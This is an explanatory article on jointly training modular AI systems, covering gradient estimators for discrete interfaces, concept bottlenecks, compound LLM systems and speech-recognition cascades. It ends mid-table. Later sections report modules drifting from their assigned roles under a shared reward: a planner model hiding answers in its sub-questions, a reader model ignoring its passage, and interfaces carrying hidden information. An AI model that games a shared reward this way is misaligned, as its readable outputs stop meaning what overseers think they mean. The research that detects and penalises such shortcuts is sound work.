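# Joint end-to-end training of modular AI systems, and how a coupled loss can be met by a shortcut

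## What is joint end-to-end training of a modular system?

Joint end-to-end training is a method for training an AI system made of several learned parts. Engineers measure the error of the system's final output and adjust all the parts together to reduce it. The older approach is to train each part on its own examples and connect the parts afterwards. *Energy-Based Models for Sequence Labeling* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 2005) defines end-to-end learning in much the same way, as making every part trainable and training them all at once on one global measure of error. Joint training often makes the final output more accurate, but a good final output does not prove that each part still does the job its designers gave it.

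A user tells a voice assistant, "Turn down the heating in the kitchen." A speech recogniser turns the recording into a transcript, and a language-understanding module turns the transcript into a command. The command consists of an intent, which is the action (lower the temperature), and slots, which are the details (the kitchen). *Do as I mean, not as I say* (2021), a paper on spoken language understanding, describes this two-stage arrangement as conventional. Each stage is a module, a learned component with an assigned job and its own parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The interface is what one module passes to the next, here the transcript. Modules that run in sequence form a cascade.

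### Error propagation

The usual reason for training the modules together is error propagation, in which the language module treats the recogniser's mistakes as what the person said. In an example from noisy recordings in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), the recogniser transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the cascade then predicted both the wrong object and the wrong action.

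Separate training does little about this, because the two modules have different training objectives. *Where are we in semantic concept extraction for Spoken Language Understanding?* (2021) points out that the recogniser's training minimises word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken), while the language module's training minimises errors in the extracted concepts. Writing "feet" for "heat" raises the word error rate as much as writing "a" for "the".

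How much this reduces accuracy depends on how many errors the transcripts contain. In *Joint Online Spoken Language Understanding and Language Modeling with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), transcripts with a 12.59% word error rate raised the error on intents by 2.87% compared with the true text, and cut the F1 score on slots by 7.77%. F1 combines the share of predicted slots that are right with the share of true slots that the module found. The effect on slots is probably larger because one wrong word can be the whole slot.

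Stronger language models do not solve the problem. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, added noise to synthesised spoken Korean questions, transcribed them and passed the transcripts to four large language models. In moderate noise, with about 7% of characters wrong, the models kept about 96% of the F1 they reached on the original questions. In the worst noise, with half the characters wrong, they kept about 67%, and the better models lost roughly the same share as the weaker ones. Warning the models in the prompt that the question might contain recognition errors did not reliably help. In one example, "the Qing dynasty" was transcribed as "the first dynasty", which produced a sensible but different question.

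In *Modular Learning*, a lecture slide deck, Langford proves that for any number of modules there is a problem on which the whole system's error rate equals the sum of the modules' error rates. The proof uses a circuit in which any single error makes the final answer wrong. Real cascades may do somewhat better because their errors overlap, and two failures on the same input produce only one wrong answer. *Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems* records an informal observation among researchers that utterances hard for one module are more likely than average to be hard for the others.

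Instead of training the modules jointly, engineers can drop the transcript and feed audio straight into a language model. Jung and Choi found that this worked better, with an F1 of 0.630 against 0.518 in the worst noise, though they tested only one audio model, on synthetic speech. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026), however, reports that cascades did better in background noise, and that speech language models mostly behave like cascades internally. Error propagation is therefore a better argument for fitting modules to one another than for removing them.

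### How the final error reaches every module

A loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

For a cascade the difficulty is that the recogniser's parameters affect the final loss only indirectly, through the transcript and then through the language module. Backpropagation handles this by working from the end towards the beginning. Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, write the n-th module as Xₙ = Fₙ(Wₙ, Xₙ₋₁), where Xₙ₋₁ is its input, Wₙ its parameters and Xₙ its output. If E is the final loss and ∂E/∂Xₙ is already known, two multiplications give the rest:

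∂E/∂Wₙ = ∂E/∂Xₙ · ∂Fₙ/∂Wₙ

∂E/∂Xₙ₋₁ = ∂E/∂Xₙ · ∂Fₙ/∂Xₙ₋₁

The top line gives the update for the module's own parameters. The bottom line gives the derivative that the previous module needs, and the process repeats back to the input. This requires each module's output to change smoothly, almost everywhere, with its parameters and its input. A transcript of whole words does not meet that condition, so a speech cascade needs an extra technique at the interface.

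A system with two parameters is enough to show both the method and its weakness. The recogniser computes z = w·x and the language module computes ŷ = v·z, with loss L = (ŷ − y)². If x = 1 and y = 1, and the parameters start at w = 1 and v = 2, then z = 1, ŷ = 2 and the loss is 1. Backpropagation gives dL/dŷ = 2(ŷ − y) = 2, so dL/dv = 2·z = 2. The derivative at the interface is dL/dz = 2·v = 4, so dL/dw = 4·x = 4.

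Now suppose the designers meant z to be a faithful copy of x. Then w = 1 was already right and only v was wrong, yet the gradient for w is twice as large as the gradient for v. One step of size 0.1 takes w to 0.6 and v to 1.8. The output becomes 1.08 and the loss falls from 1 to 0.0064. Further steps settle near w = 0.56 and v = 1.79. The output is now correct, but the module containing w, which was right before training, no longer copies x faithfully.

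The end loss, meaning the error on the final output, determines the product of w and v but not what z means. Every pair with w·v = 1 gives zero loss, including (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (−1, −1). With (10, 0.1), the interface value z is ten times too large, and the language module scales it back down. With (−1, −1), z has the wrong sign, so anyone who read it would conclude the opposite of what is true. More data of the same kind does not help, because if the correct answer is always y = x, all these pairs are right on every example.

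An intermediate loss does fix it. This is the error of one module's own output against a label for that output, and engineers add it to the end loss with a weight λ:

L = L_end + λ·L_intermediate

In the small case, with the label 1 for z, this becomes (v·w·x − y)² + λ(w·x − 1)². For any λ above zero, the total is zero only when w = 1 and v = 1. Someone has to supply the label, which for a recogniser is a written transcript of the recording.

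A consistency loss avoids some of that labelling by penalising disagreement between modules, or between an input and its reconstruction after a round trip. For instance, a speech synthesiser can read the recogniser's transcript aloud, and the loss can measure how far the result is from the original recording, so nobody needs to write a transcript or name the right command. An end loss over several modules and a consistency loss are both coupled losses, because their values depend on the parameters of two or more modules together. Both can also be met by a shortcut. The small case above, with y equal to x, is already a round trip in which w encodes and v decodes, and (10, 0.1) reconstructs the input perfectly. Losses that only reward agreement can have an even simpler minimum, where the modules output the same constant whatever the input. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*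 (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes this collapse.

### Training regimes

In independent training, each module learns from its own labels. The recogniser is trained on recordings paired with true transcripts, and the language module on true transcripts paired with the right commands. In use, however, the language module receives the recogniser's transcripts, which contain errors that were absent from its training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) gives this mismatch as a reason why independent training tends to perform worse.

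Sequential training removes the mismatch. Engineers finish the recogniser, freeze it so that its parameters no longer change, and train the language module on the recogniser's outputs. In the small case, w stays at 1 and gradient descent brings v from 2 down to 1, which is the solution the designers wanted. But only the language module adapts, so the recogniser cannot learn that "heat" matters more than "the".

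Joint training updates both modules. It can start from random parameters or from separately pretrained modules, and people usually call the second case joint fine-tuning.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) compared independent, sequential and joint training on images. The first module predicts concepts that people have named, such as bone spurs in a knee x-ray or the wing colour of a bird, and the second predicts the arthritis grade or the bird species from those concepts alone. The joint version minimises the combined objective above. Only the end loss is left as λ goes to zero, while joint training amounts to sequential training as λ grows without limit, because the concept labels alone then determine the first module. The errors on unseen images were as follows.

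| Training | Knee: grade | Knee: concepts | Birds: species | Birds: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| End loss only | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The knee figures are root mean squared errors. The models with only an end loss have no output that corresponds to a named concept, so Koh and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a simple read-out from the network's internal values.

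Joint training did much better than sequential training on the bird task but no better on the knee task, so its benefit depends on the task. The mismatch in independent training made results slightly worse on the knee task and did no visible harm on the bird task. As the two-parameter case suggests, training with no intermediate loss (the last row) gives answers that are about as good or better, but makes the concepts much harder to find inside the model.

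A model with low concept error can still pass other information through its interface. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) trained models whose interface held a single concept. The jointly trained model predicted the target far better than a predictor given the true value of that concept, so its interface must have carried something besides the concept.

The choice between starting from scratch and starting from pretrained modules depends partly on whether the problem can be learned at all without intermediate labels. Langford gives an extreme example in which a learner must recover plain messages from ones encrypted with AES, a standard encryption method. Assuming nobody can break AES, this is hopeless from input and output alone. But AES decomposes into simple logic gates, and each gate is easy to learn from examples of its own inputs and outputs. He advises using all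 the knowledge of the subproblems first and keeping gradient descent on the whole system for the final tuning.

Yu, Amizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Making Classical Machine Learning Pipelines Differentiable*, follow that order with older kinds of models, such as decision trees. They translate a trained pipeline into a neural network that makes the same or nearly the same predictions, then fine-tune its parts together. They report that this can raise the final accuracy, and that the parameters carried over from the old pipeline give the network an informative starting point.

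### Origin in document reading

In *A Framework for the Cooperation of Learning Algorithms*, Bottou and Gallinari (1990) had already described how to train several modules on a single loss. They noted that builders of speech and image systems trained modules one after another and then linked them, with no guarantee that any module's behaviour served the overall goal. Their method instead gives each module three equations, which compute its output, the derivatives it passes back, and the gradient of its own parameters. One system can then combine quite different kinds of module.

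The large practical demonstration was a bank check reader, presented by Bottou, Le Cun and Bengio (1997) in *Global Training of Document Processing Systems using Graph Transformer Networks*. Its modules exchange graphs. One module finds the amount on the check, another proposes places to cut it into characters, a neural network scores each candidate character, and a grammar removes strings that cannot be amounts. Each path through the graph is a possible reading, and the penalties along it add up to its score. The engineers first trained the character network on labelled characters, then trained the entire system on whole checks with only the correct amount as a label. According to Le Cun and colleagues, the system read 50% of checks correctly, rejected 49% and got 1% wrong, and had been in use at a bank since June 1996.

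Those figures do not isolate what joint training added. LeCun and colleagues measured that in 1998 on a related system for reading words written with a pen. They pretrained the network on about 100,000 isolated characters, then trained the whole system on 3,500 words. Without a dictionary, word errors fell from 38% to 26% in one version and from 22.5% to 17% in another. With a dictionary of about 25,000 words, they fell from 4.6% to 3.2%, or from roughly 40 mistakes to 28 on a test set of 881 words. Some of the gain may come from the extra 3,500 words rather than from joint training, because the earlier error rates were measured before the systems had seen those words.

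However, there is good reason to expect the whole-word loss itself to help. A recogniser inside such a system has to reject badly cut characters, which are hard to label. Half of a "4", for example, could arguably be labelled as a "1" or as nothing. The whole-word loss trains the recogniser to reject bad cuts without anyone having to label them.

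## How can training pass through a discrete interface?

A transcript of whole words blocks backpropagation because it does not change smoothly with the recogniser's scores. Suppose the recogniser scores "Feet down" at 2.0 and "Heat down" at 1.6, and passes on the transcript with the higher score. If the score for "Heat down" rises to 1.61, "Feet down" still scores higher, so the language module receives the same words and the end loss does not change. The derivative of the loss with respect to the "Heat down" score is therefore zero, except at an exact tie, where the output jumps from one transcript to the other and the derivative is undefined. A parser that passes on only its highest-scoring tree has the same problem.

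The language module can still learn, since it treats the transcript as a fixed input. The recogniser gets no update from the end loss, even though a large enough change in its scores would have produced the right command. Sampling the transcript from its probabilities does not help by itself, because a random draw has no well-defined gradient either, as Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) point out in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*.

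Niculae, Corro and colleagues (2023), in *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks*, sort the remedies into continuous relaxation (replace the choice with something smooth), surrogate gradients (keep the choice and substitute an artificial derivative) and probabilistic estimation (minimise the average loss over random choices). Most of them start from the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities:

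pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the score of option i. Scores of 2.0 for A and 1.6 for B give them probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.4. Let f(i) be the end loss when the language module receives option i. A leads to the wrong command, so f(A) = 1, and B leads to the right one, so f(B) = 0.

### Passing numbers instead of words

The simplest remedy is to stop choosing. The recogniser can pass on its probabilities, and the language module then receives a weighted average of the vectors that represent the options:

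z = Σᵢ pᵢeᵢ

where eᵢ is the vector for option i. This average changes smoothly with the scores, so ordinary backpropagation gives the exact gradient of f(z) in one forward and one backward pass, with no random noise.

However, the gradient is biased if the finished system will pass on whole words, because the loss for a mixture is generally not the average of the losses for the separate words. Suppose the language module's loss is s², where s is the share of A in the mixture. The loss is 1 for pure A and 0 for pure B, as before. The mixture with s = 0.6 has a loss of only 0.36, whereas a recogniser that picked A six times out of ten would have an average loss of 0.6.

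*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) notes that relaxation applies only when the next module is well defined for continuous input. A database does not meet this condition because it cannot run a query that is 60% one command and 40% another.

Engineers can also pass hidden vectors, the numbers a network computes internally, instead of words. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) uses a small network called a projector to convert a game-playing agent's vectors into input for a language model. It first trains the projector alone, with both models frozen, so that the language model outputs the agent's moves. It then trains the projector and the language model together by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries outputs and receives a reward for good ones. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) connects two language models through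 their hidden vectors and also tunes the connection with supervised training before reinforcement learning.

A person can still understand "60% feet, 40% heat", but needs extra tools to read a hidden vector. Even probabilities may carry more information than their labels suggest, as the single-concept interface described earlier did.

### Averaging the cost over several outputs

The interface can keep its words if training minimises the expected cost, which is the average cost weighted by probability:

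L = Σᵢ pᵢ f(i)

Each f(i) is now just a number attached to an option, and the recogniser's scores affect L smoothly through the probabilities. Differentiating the softmax gives a simple rule for the score of any option k:

∂L/∂θₖ = pₖ(f(k) − L)

Gradient descent lowers the scores of options with above-average loss and raises the scores of those with below-average loss. The rule has no bias or variance, but it requires running the language module once for every option. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) calls this impractical when f is a neural network. It may be feasible for a choice among ten intents, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word transcripts.

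For transcripts, engineers can instead compute the expected cost over a short list of the recogniser's best hypotheses, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one. If the list contains only A and B, this cost is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The gradient on A's score is 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.24, and on B's it is 0.4 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.24. A gradient descent step of size 1 lowers A's score by 0.24 and raises B's by the same amount. A's probability drops from 0.6 to about 0.48, so "Heat down" becomes the top transcript.

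The language module runs once per hypothesis, and the loss can be any number, such as a count of wrong slots. Leaving hypotheses off the list introduces a bias. If all ten hypotheses on a list have a loss of 1, every f(k) − L is zero and the recogniser learns nothing, even if the correct transcript ranked eleventh.

Every hypothesis remains ordinary text, but the rule uses only its loss and its probability. If the person had said A, and B were a recognition error that happened to produce the right command, the calculation would be the same and the recogniser would learn to prefer the wrong words. An intermediate loss on the transcript would favour A.

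### Sampling one output

The score-function estimator, or REINFORCE, replaces the sum with a random draw. The recogniser draws one transcript z, the language module processes it, and the gradient estimate is

g = f(z) · ∇ log p(z)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the scores. In the example, the derivative of log p(A) with respect to A's score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A draw of A therefore gives an estimate of 0.4 for that score, and a draw of B gives zero because B costs nothing. Since A comes up 60% of the time, the average is 0.24, which is exactly right, although no single draw ever gives 0.24.

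Subtracting a fixed number, called a baseline, from the cost reduces this noise without changing the average. With a baseline of 0.6, a draw of A gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and a draw of B gives (−0.6) × (−0.6) = 0.36. The average is still 0.24, and the standard deviation falls from about 0.20 to 0.10.

The main weakness of REINFORCE is the variance of its gradient estimates. According to Jang and colleagues, this variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the sample, which slows learning. The method's great advantage is that it needs only the loss of the sampled output, so the next module can be a search engine or a person giving a rating. *Understanding the Mechanics of SPIGOT* (2020) lists minimum risk training in machine translation among the uses of REINFORCE. Minimum risk training lowers the expected loss of the model's translations, much as in the example with A and B.

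### Straight-through and Gumbel-softmax

The straight-through estimator keeps the word in the forward pass and treats the choice as the identity function in the backward pass. Let D be a vector with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The estimate is

g = ∂f/∂D · ∂p/∂θ

The derivative ∂f/∂D measures how the loss would change if the chosen word were slightly blended with another. The forward pass never blends words, so the gradient describes a different system from the one that actually runs.

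Wang and Bui explain that the estimator is biased because, on average, it replaces the true difference in cost between two options with a straight-line guess from the slope at one of them. In the s² example, the true difference between A and B is 1, but the slope is 2 at A and 0 at B. The estimate for A's score is 0.48 when the recogniser draws A and 0 when it draws B, for an average of 0.288, which is 20% too large. A more sharply curved cost could give the wrong sign. A language module has many layers, and *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), which credits the method to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, notes that the sign is guaranteed to be right only for a single layer of neurons.

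ReinMax, a later variant, averages the slopes at both options. In the s² example this gives exactly 0.24. But its estimates are noisier than straight-through's. In one of Wang and Bui's tests, the standard deviation was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through.

Gumbel-softmax smooths a random draw. Adding a random number gᵢ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to each log pᵢ and picking the largest total is equivalent to drawing an option with its proper probability. Gumbel-softmax adds the same noise but replaces the final pick with a softmax:

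yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how close the result is to a single choice. Suppose the noise is 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B. The totals are then −0.31 and −0.02, so B wins. At τ = 1, B gets a weight of 0.57 and A gets 0.43. At τ = 0.1, B gets 0.95, which is close to choosing B alone. Low temperatures reduce the bias but raise the variance, because the weights barely change with the scores on most draws but change sharply when two options nearly tie. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training.

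They also describe a straight-through version, which sends the winning option to the next module and uses the smooth weights only in the backward pass. Like plain straight-through, both versions need the next module to be differentiable in its input.

The best estimator depends on the task. Jang and colleagues measured the following losses on handwritten digits, using hidden variables that each take one of ten values. Lower losses are better. MuProp is an unbiased estimator that reduces the noise of REINFORCE.

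| Estimator | Completing half a digit | Generating digits |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 73.1 | 110.6 |
| MuProp | 63.0 | 107.0 |
| Straight-through | 61.8 | 110.9 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 59.0 | 101.5 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 59.7 | 107.8 |

Straight-through was much better than REINFORCE on one task and slightly worse on the other. *MuProp* (2015) had also reported that straight-through works well in practice but is clearly worse than the unbiased estimator on certain tasks. These models had 20 hidden variables per layer, a tiny space compared with that of possible transcripts, so the ranking may not carry over to speech.

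The methods compare as follows when the finished system passes on whole words.

| Method | Bias | Variance | Runs of the next module | Interface during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Yes | None | 1 | Readable mixture |
| Sum over all options | None | None | 1 per option | Words |
| Short list | From omitted options | None for a fixed list | 1 per hypothesis | Words |
| REINFORCE | None | High | 1 per draw | Words |
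| Straight-through | Yes | Usually low | 1 per draw | Words |
| Gumbel-softmax | Yes, less at low temperature | Higher at low temperature | 1 per draw | Mixture, nearly one word at low temperature |

Straight-through Gumbel-softmax also passes words. SPIGOT is a relative of straight-through designed for trees. Even when the interface uses words, they may not keep their usual meaning, which is also a worry for natural language autoencoders.

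### Language models that exchange text

Many recent systems consist of several large language models that write to one another, often with search engines or code interpreters in between. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi et al., 2025), a survey of 26 methods, calls any system that combines interacting components a "compound AI system". No gradient passes between the components because they exchange sampled text, and some are commercial models whose parameters the engineers cannot access.

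The survey classifies methods by whether they can change the system's structure and by whether they learn from written feedback or from numbers. TextGrad and DSPy both keep the structure fixed. TextGrad uses written feedback. One language model criticises the final answer, another turns the criticism into suggestions for each component, and a third rewrites the prompts. DSPy uses a numerical score to collect examples from successful runs, then adds them to the prompts. Lee and colleagues observe that methods using written feedback have no proof of convergence and can require many expensive model calls. They also criticise the field for testing mostly on common, relatively easy datasets.

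*Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) probably belongs with the numerical methods. It gives every adjustable component a local reward, a learned score for that component's output. The score should rank outputs in the same order as the global reward, which measures the whole system's final answer. The procedure has six steps.

1. Run the system up to one component and sample two different outputs from it.
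2. Finish the run from each output, several times if the later components are random, and average the global rewards. Label the output with the higher average y⁺ and the other y⁻.
3. Train the local reward r on many such pairs by minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where x is the component's input and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). This loss falls as the preferred output's score rises above the other's.
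4. Pick a component at random and adjust it to increase its local reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts model parameters, while search methods adjust prompts, numerical settings or the choice of model.
5. Keep the change only if it also raises the global reward on a small validation set.
6. Collect some fresh pairs and update the local rewards, because changing one component can alter which outputs are useful elsewhere.

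The average in step 2 corresponds to f(i) in the speech example, with a reward in place of a cost. The local reward predicts this average using little compute, so a component can try many outputs without running the whole system for each one.

Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems, each built for a different task. They gave it about 710 full system runs on average, compared with about 800 for TextGrad and 790 for DSPy. The scores below are percentages on each task's own measure.

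| Task (test items) | Before tuning | Best other method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation (99) | 21.21 | 21.89, REINFORCE | 24.24 |
| Medical questions (500) | 57.46 | 67.93, LLMSelector | 69.13 |
| Biomedical retrieval (96) | 40.73 | 41.40, DSPy | 50.54 |
| Questions needing several facts (100) | 33.80 | 44.90, DSPy | 50.48 |
| Code generation (70) | 36.67 | 35.71, TextGrad | 38.92 |

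Optimas was the only method that improved all five systems. Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best baseline, but using the best competing score for each task gives about 10.6%. Their recommendation gain matches a comparison with the untuned system rather than with REINFORCE, and their code gain leaves out the untuned system, which beat every other baseline on that task.

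The test sets are small, and in product recommendation the gain over the untuned system is about three more correct items out of 99. This task was also the only one where Optimas trained model parameters. In the other four, it adjusted prompts, settings and model choices, so the results are better evidence for coordinated tuning than for joint training in the strict sense.

The local rewards seem informative. On average, they scored the better of two outputs higher 78% of the time, though only 65% of the time on medical questions. GPT-4o, given 20 examples, did no better than chance. The convergence proof guarantees only that, under its assumptions, Optimas reaches a point where no change to a single component would help. It could remain stuck there if two components need to change together.

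Components still exchange ordinary text, and a person can inspect which outputs a local reward scores highly. On questions needing several facts, the reward came to score short outputs higher because the final score penalises extra words, and the tuned prompt limited output length. A local reward measures only whether a component's output helps the rest of the system, unlike an intermediate loss, which uses a label for what that output should be.

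### Joint reinforcement learning in 2026

Several projects published in 2026 train the language models' own parameters with one reward for the final answer. The usual algorithms derive from REINFORCE. They run the whole system several times on the same problem, use the group's average reward as a baseline, and make the text from runs that score above it more likely.

*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to three arrangements of Qwen3 models on mathematics and coding problems. In the first, a generator answers and an evaluator can send the answer back. In the second, three models answer and a fourth combines their answers. In the third, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers attempt the problem, and a synthesiser writes the final answer.

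Training improved every arrangement. With 1.7-billion-parameter models and separate parameters for each role, the generator and evaluator rose from 28.7% to 57.6% on mathematics. But one model trained by itself reached 49.9% with a single response, so much of the improvement did not require joint training. A fairer comparison puts copies of that single trained model into every role. Only the generator and evaluator with separate parameters beat this baseline, at all three model sizes in mathematics and at the two smaller sizes in coding. Zeng and colleagues trained each configuration once, so small differences could be due to chance.

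The evaluator's assigned job was to judge correctness, but the reward trained it to perform a useful check for completeness. It mostly sent back answers that had hit the length limit, and the generator learned to finish them on the next turn. At the two larger sizes, a fixed rule that retried every cut-off answer did about as well as the trained evaluator.

A shared reward also gives poor information about which module deserves credit. If a good plan fails because a worker makes an arithmetic mistake, the plan gets the same low reward as the mistake. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes two partial remedies: normalising rewards separately for each agent, and using Shapley values, which estimate an agent's average contribution across different possible teams. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes M-GRPO, which estimates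 each agent's contribution by comparing teams and can then update the agents independently.

Other work aims to train models that cooperate well in more than one system. *Training Language Models to Cooperate with Inference-Time Controllers* (2026) trains one model to play several roles, such as critic and judge. The hypothesis is that the model will then handle new combinations of those roles. *Compositional RL* (2026) rewards a model for the result of the system it belongs to, and reports that this produced the strongest collaborator in 21 of 24 settings. It also reports that a model's individual strength was largely uncorrelated with how much it added to a group, which is a good reason to train on the system's result.

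*Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?* (Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of how a shared reward can change what modules pass through a readable interface. In one of its systems, a 7-billion-parameter model receives a question with supporting passages and splits it into sub-questions, which a much weaker model answers. Training used REINFORCE, with a reward based on the final answer. Accuracy rose by 0.31, to 0.55, but the share of sub-questions that contained the correct answer also rose, from 0.14 to 0.60. The stronger model was solving the problem and leaving the weaker one to copy the result. This was visible in the sub-questions but not in the accuracy figures.

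To prevent this, Cao and colleagues add a penalty called Role Anchor. For each possible next token v (a word or part of a word), they compute how much the role instruction changes its log-probability:

u(v) = log p(v | role prompt) − log p(v | neutral prompt)

The method subtracts the average of u over the most likely tokens, then penalises the squared difference between the result and its value before reinforcement learning. The model can change its general predictions, but the role instruction has to keep roughly its original effect.

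With the penalty, the share of sub-questions containing the answer stayed at 0.14, and the accuracy gain shrank to 0.057. Averaged over three training runs, 86% of the original gain disappeared. Planted answers may account for less than 86% of the gain, because the penalty can also block legitimate learning. In a separate comparison of penalty strengths, the strongest penalty gave an accuracy of 0.35, which would preserve about a third of the gain.

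Their other system retrieves a passage from Wikipedia and has a reader model answer a yes/no question from it. Cao and colleagues replaced the passage with one that implied the opposite answer and checked whether the reader's answer changed to match. The reader scored 0.86 on this test before reinforcement learning and 0.54 afterwards, barely above the 0.506 expected from a reader that ignored the passage. With the Role Anchor penalty, the score stayed at about 0.87, but accuracy on the original questions was 0.380, compared with 0.447 without the penalty. Role Anchor needs access to token probabilities and trainable parameters, so it cannot protect a component that engineers can reach only through a commercial interface.

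## How are speech recognisers trained with the modules that use their output?

A system can avoid transcription errors by working directly from audio. *Towards End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (Serdyuk, Wang and colleagues, 2018) trained a single network this way to choose among 35 intents, using 320 hours of spoken commands for virtual reality devices. The network was correct 74.1% of the time, while a conventional language module reached 80.9% on a recogniser's transcripts and 84.0% on the true ones. The audio network had only 0.4 million parameters, against 15.5 million for the conventional system, so its small size might explain much of the gap.

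### Keeping a transcript in the middle

In *From Audio to Semantics*, Haghani, Narayanan and colleagues (2018) made a fairer comparison using requests to Google Home. They used 24 million recordings for training and 16,000 for testing. Each system had to output a domain (such as media), an intent and any arguments (their word for slots). They built four designs from encoders, which turn a sequence into vectors, and decoders, which produce an output one symbol at a time.

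- The direct model writes the domain, intent and arguments straight from the audio.
- The joint model is the same network, but it writes the transcript before the domain, intent and arguments.
- The multitask model has one encoder for the audio and two decoders, one for the transcript and one for the meaning.
- The multistage model is a cascade, in which a recogniser writes a transcript and a second network reads it.

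As a baseline, Haghani and colleagues trained the two stages of a multistage model independently. They also trained the stages jointly, letting the gradient flow back to the recogniser through each character it passed on. In one version the recogniser always passed on its most probable character, and in the other it sampled one from its predicted probabilities. Every model that produced a transcript also had a loss on that transcript, so no recogniser learned only from the loss on the final output.

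Their main measure was argument word error rate, which counts only the words in the arguments and treats a missing or spurious argument as 100% wrong. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Intent F1 | Argument WER | Transcript WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multistage, independent | 95.1 | 15.04 | 5.9 |
| Direct | 94.2 | 18.22 | no transcript |
| Joint | 95.7 | 14.93 | 5.5 |
| Multitask | 95.8 | 15.02 | 5.7 |
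| Multistage, most probable character | 95.4 | 14.84 | 5.9 |
| Multistage, random character | 95.2 | 12.29 | 6.0 |

The direct and joint models have identical networks with 97 million parameters, but the joint model writes the transcript first, which cut the argument error from 18.22% to 14.93%. This is good evidence that an intermediate text representation is crucial. It matters most for arguments and much less for intents, probably because an argument is largely a copy of words the person said, and the transcript loss provides a label for each of those words.

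The best jointly trained model made 18% fewer argument errors than the independent baseline (12.29% against 15.04%), but nearly all of that gain appeared only when the recogniser passed on randomly drawn characters. Random drawing also exposes the second stage to many different transcripts, including wrong ones, so that stage may have learned to cope with recognition errors. A version with randomly drawn characters and a frozen recogniser would have separated this effect from that of the gradient, but the comparison did not include one.

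A second experiment shows more clearly how joint training affected the recogniser. Haghani and colleagues had produced the correct labels by running a hand-written grammar on the true transcripts. They ran the same grammar on each model's transcripts, so any difference had to come from the recogniser. The argument error was 11.89% for the independent recogniser and 11.26% for the one trained jointly with random characters, a relative fall of about 5%. The jointly trained recogniser therefore did better on the words that mattered, even though its overall word error rate was slightly higher, at 6.0% against 5.9%. Joint training should have this effect if words like "heat" matter more to the task than words like "the". The effect is small, though, and the recogniser trained with its most probable characters did worse than the independent one, at 12.59%.

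### Text or vectors at the interface

Haghani and colleagues passed characters between the stages. Raju, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *On joint training with interfaces for spoken language understanding*, compared several kinds of interface at Amazon Alexa. The text interface passes on the words of the best transcript. The neural interfaces pass on something richer:

- the recogniser's own learned vector for each word piece (tied embeddings);
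- its probabilities at each position (posterior);
- its internal vector for each word piece it outputs (hidden);
- the words, plus access to the encoder's vectors for the whole recording (audio attention).

The RNN-Transducer, a common type of recogniser that can transcribe while the person is still speaking, computes a vector for every combination of a moment in the audio and a position in the transcript. The hidden interface therefore needs a rule for choosing which vectors to pass on. For each word piece, Raju and colleagues use the vector from the moment when that piece was most probable.

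Neural interfaces allow ordinary backpropagation, so the modules can learn from the sum of a transcript loss and a language-understanding loss. The text interface does not, so Raju and colleagues train it with a sequence loss, the expected error over the short list of candidates described earlier, where errors are wrong words or wrong slots. Each candidate is an output of the whole system, so changing its probability adjusts both modules. They also add the sequence loss when training the neural interfaces.

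The text interface has the practical advantage of working with language modules pretrained on text. These modules take words as input, so they cannot readily accept the recogniser's hidden vectors. Raju and colleagues therefore tested the hidden and audio-attention interfaces only with a language module trained from scratch. With the text interface, they could also use BERT, which was pretrained on large amounts of text.

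The results below come from SLURP, a public set of 58 hours of spoken commands. SLU-F1 is an F1 score on slots that gives partial credit when the slot is right but some of its words are wrong. All the systems use the RNN-Transducer.

| Language module | Training and interface | Transcript WER | Intent accuracy | SLU-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Independent, text | 16.9 | 78.00 | 67.56 |
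| From scratch | Joint, text | 16.7 | 78.71 | 67.89 |
| From scratch | Joint, hidden | 16.9 | 78.79 | 68.37 |
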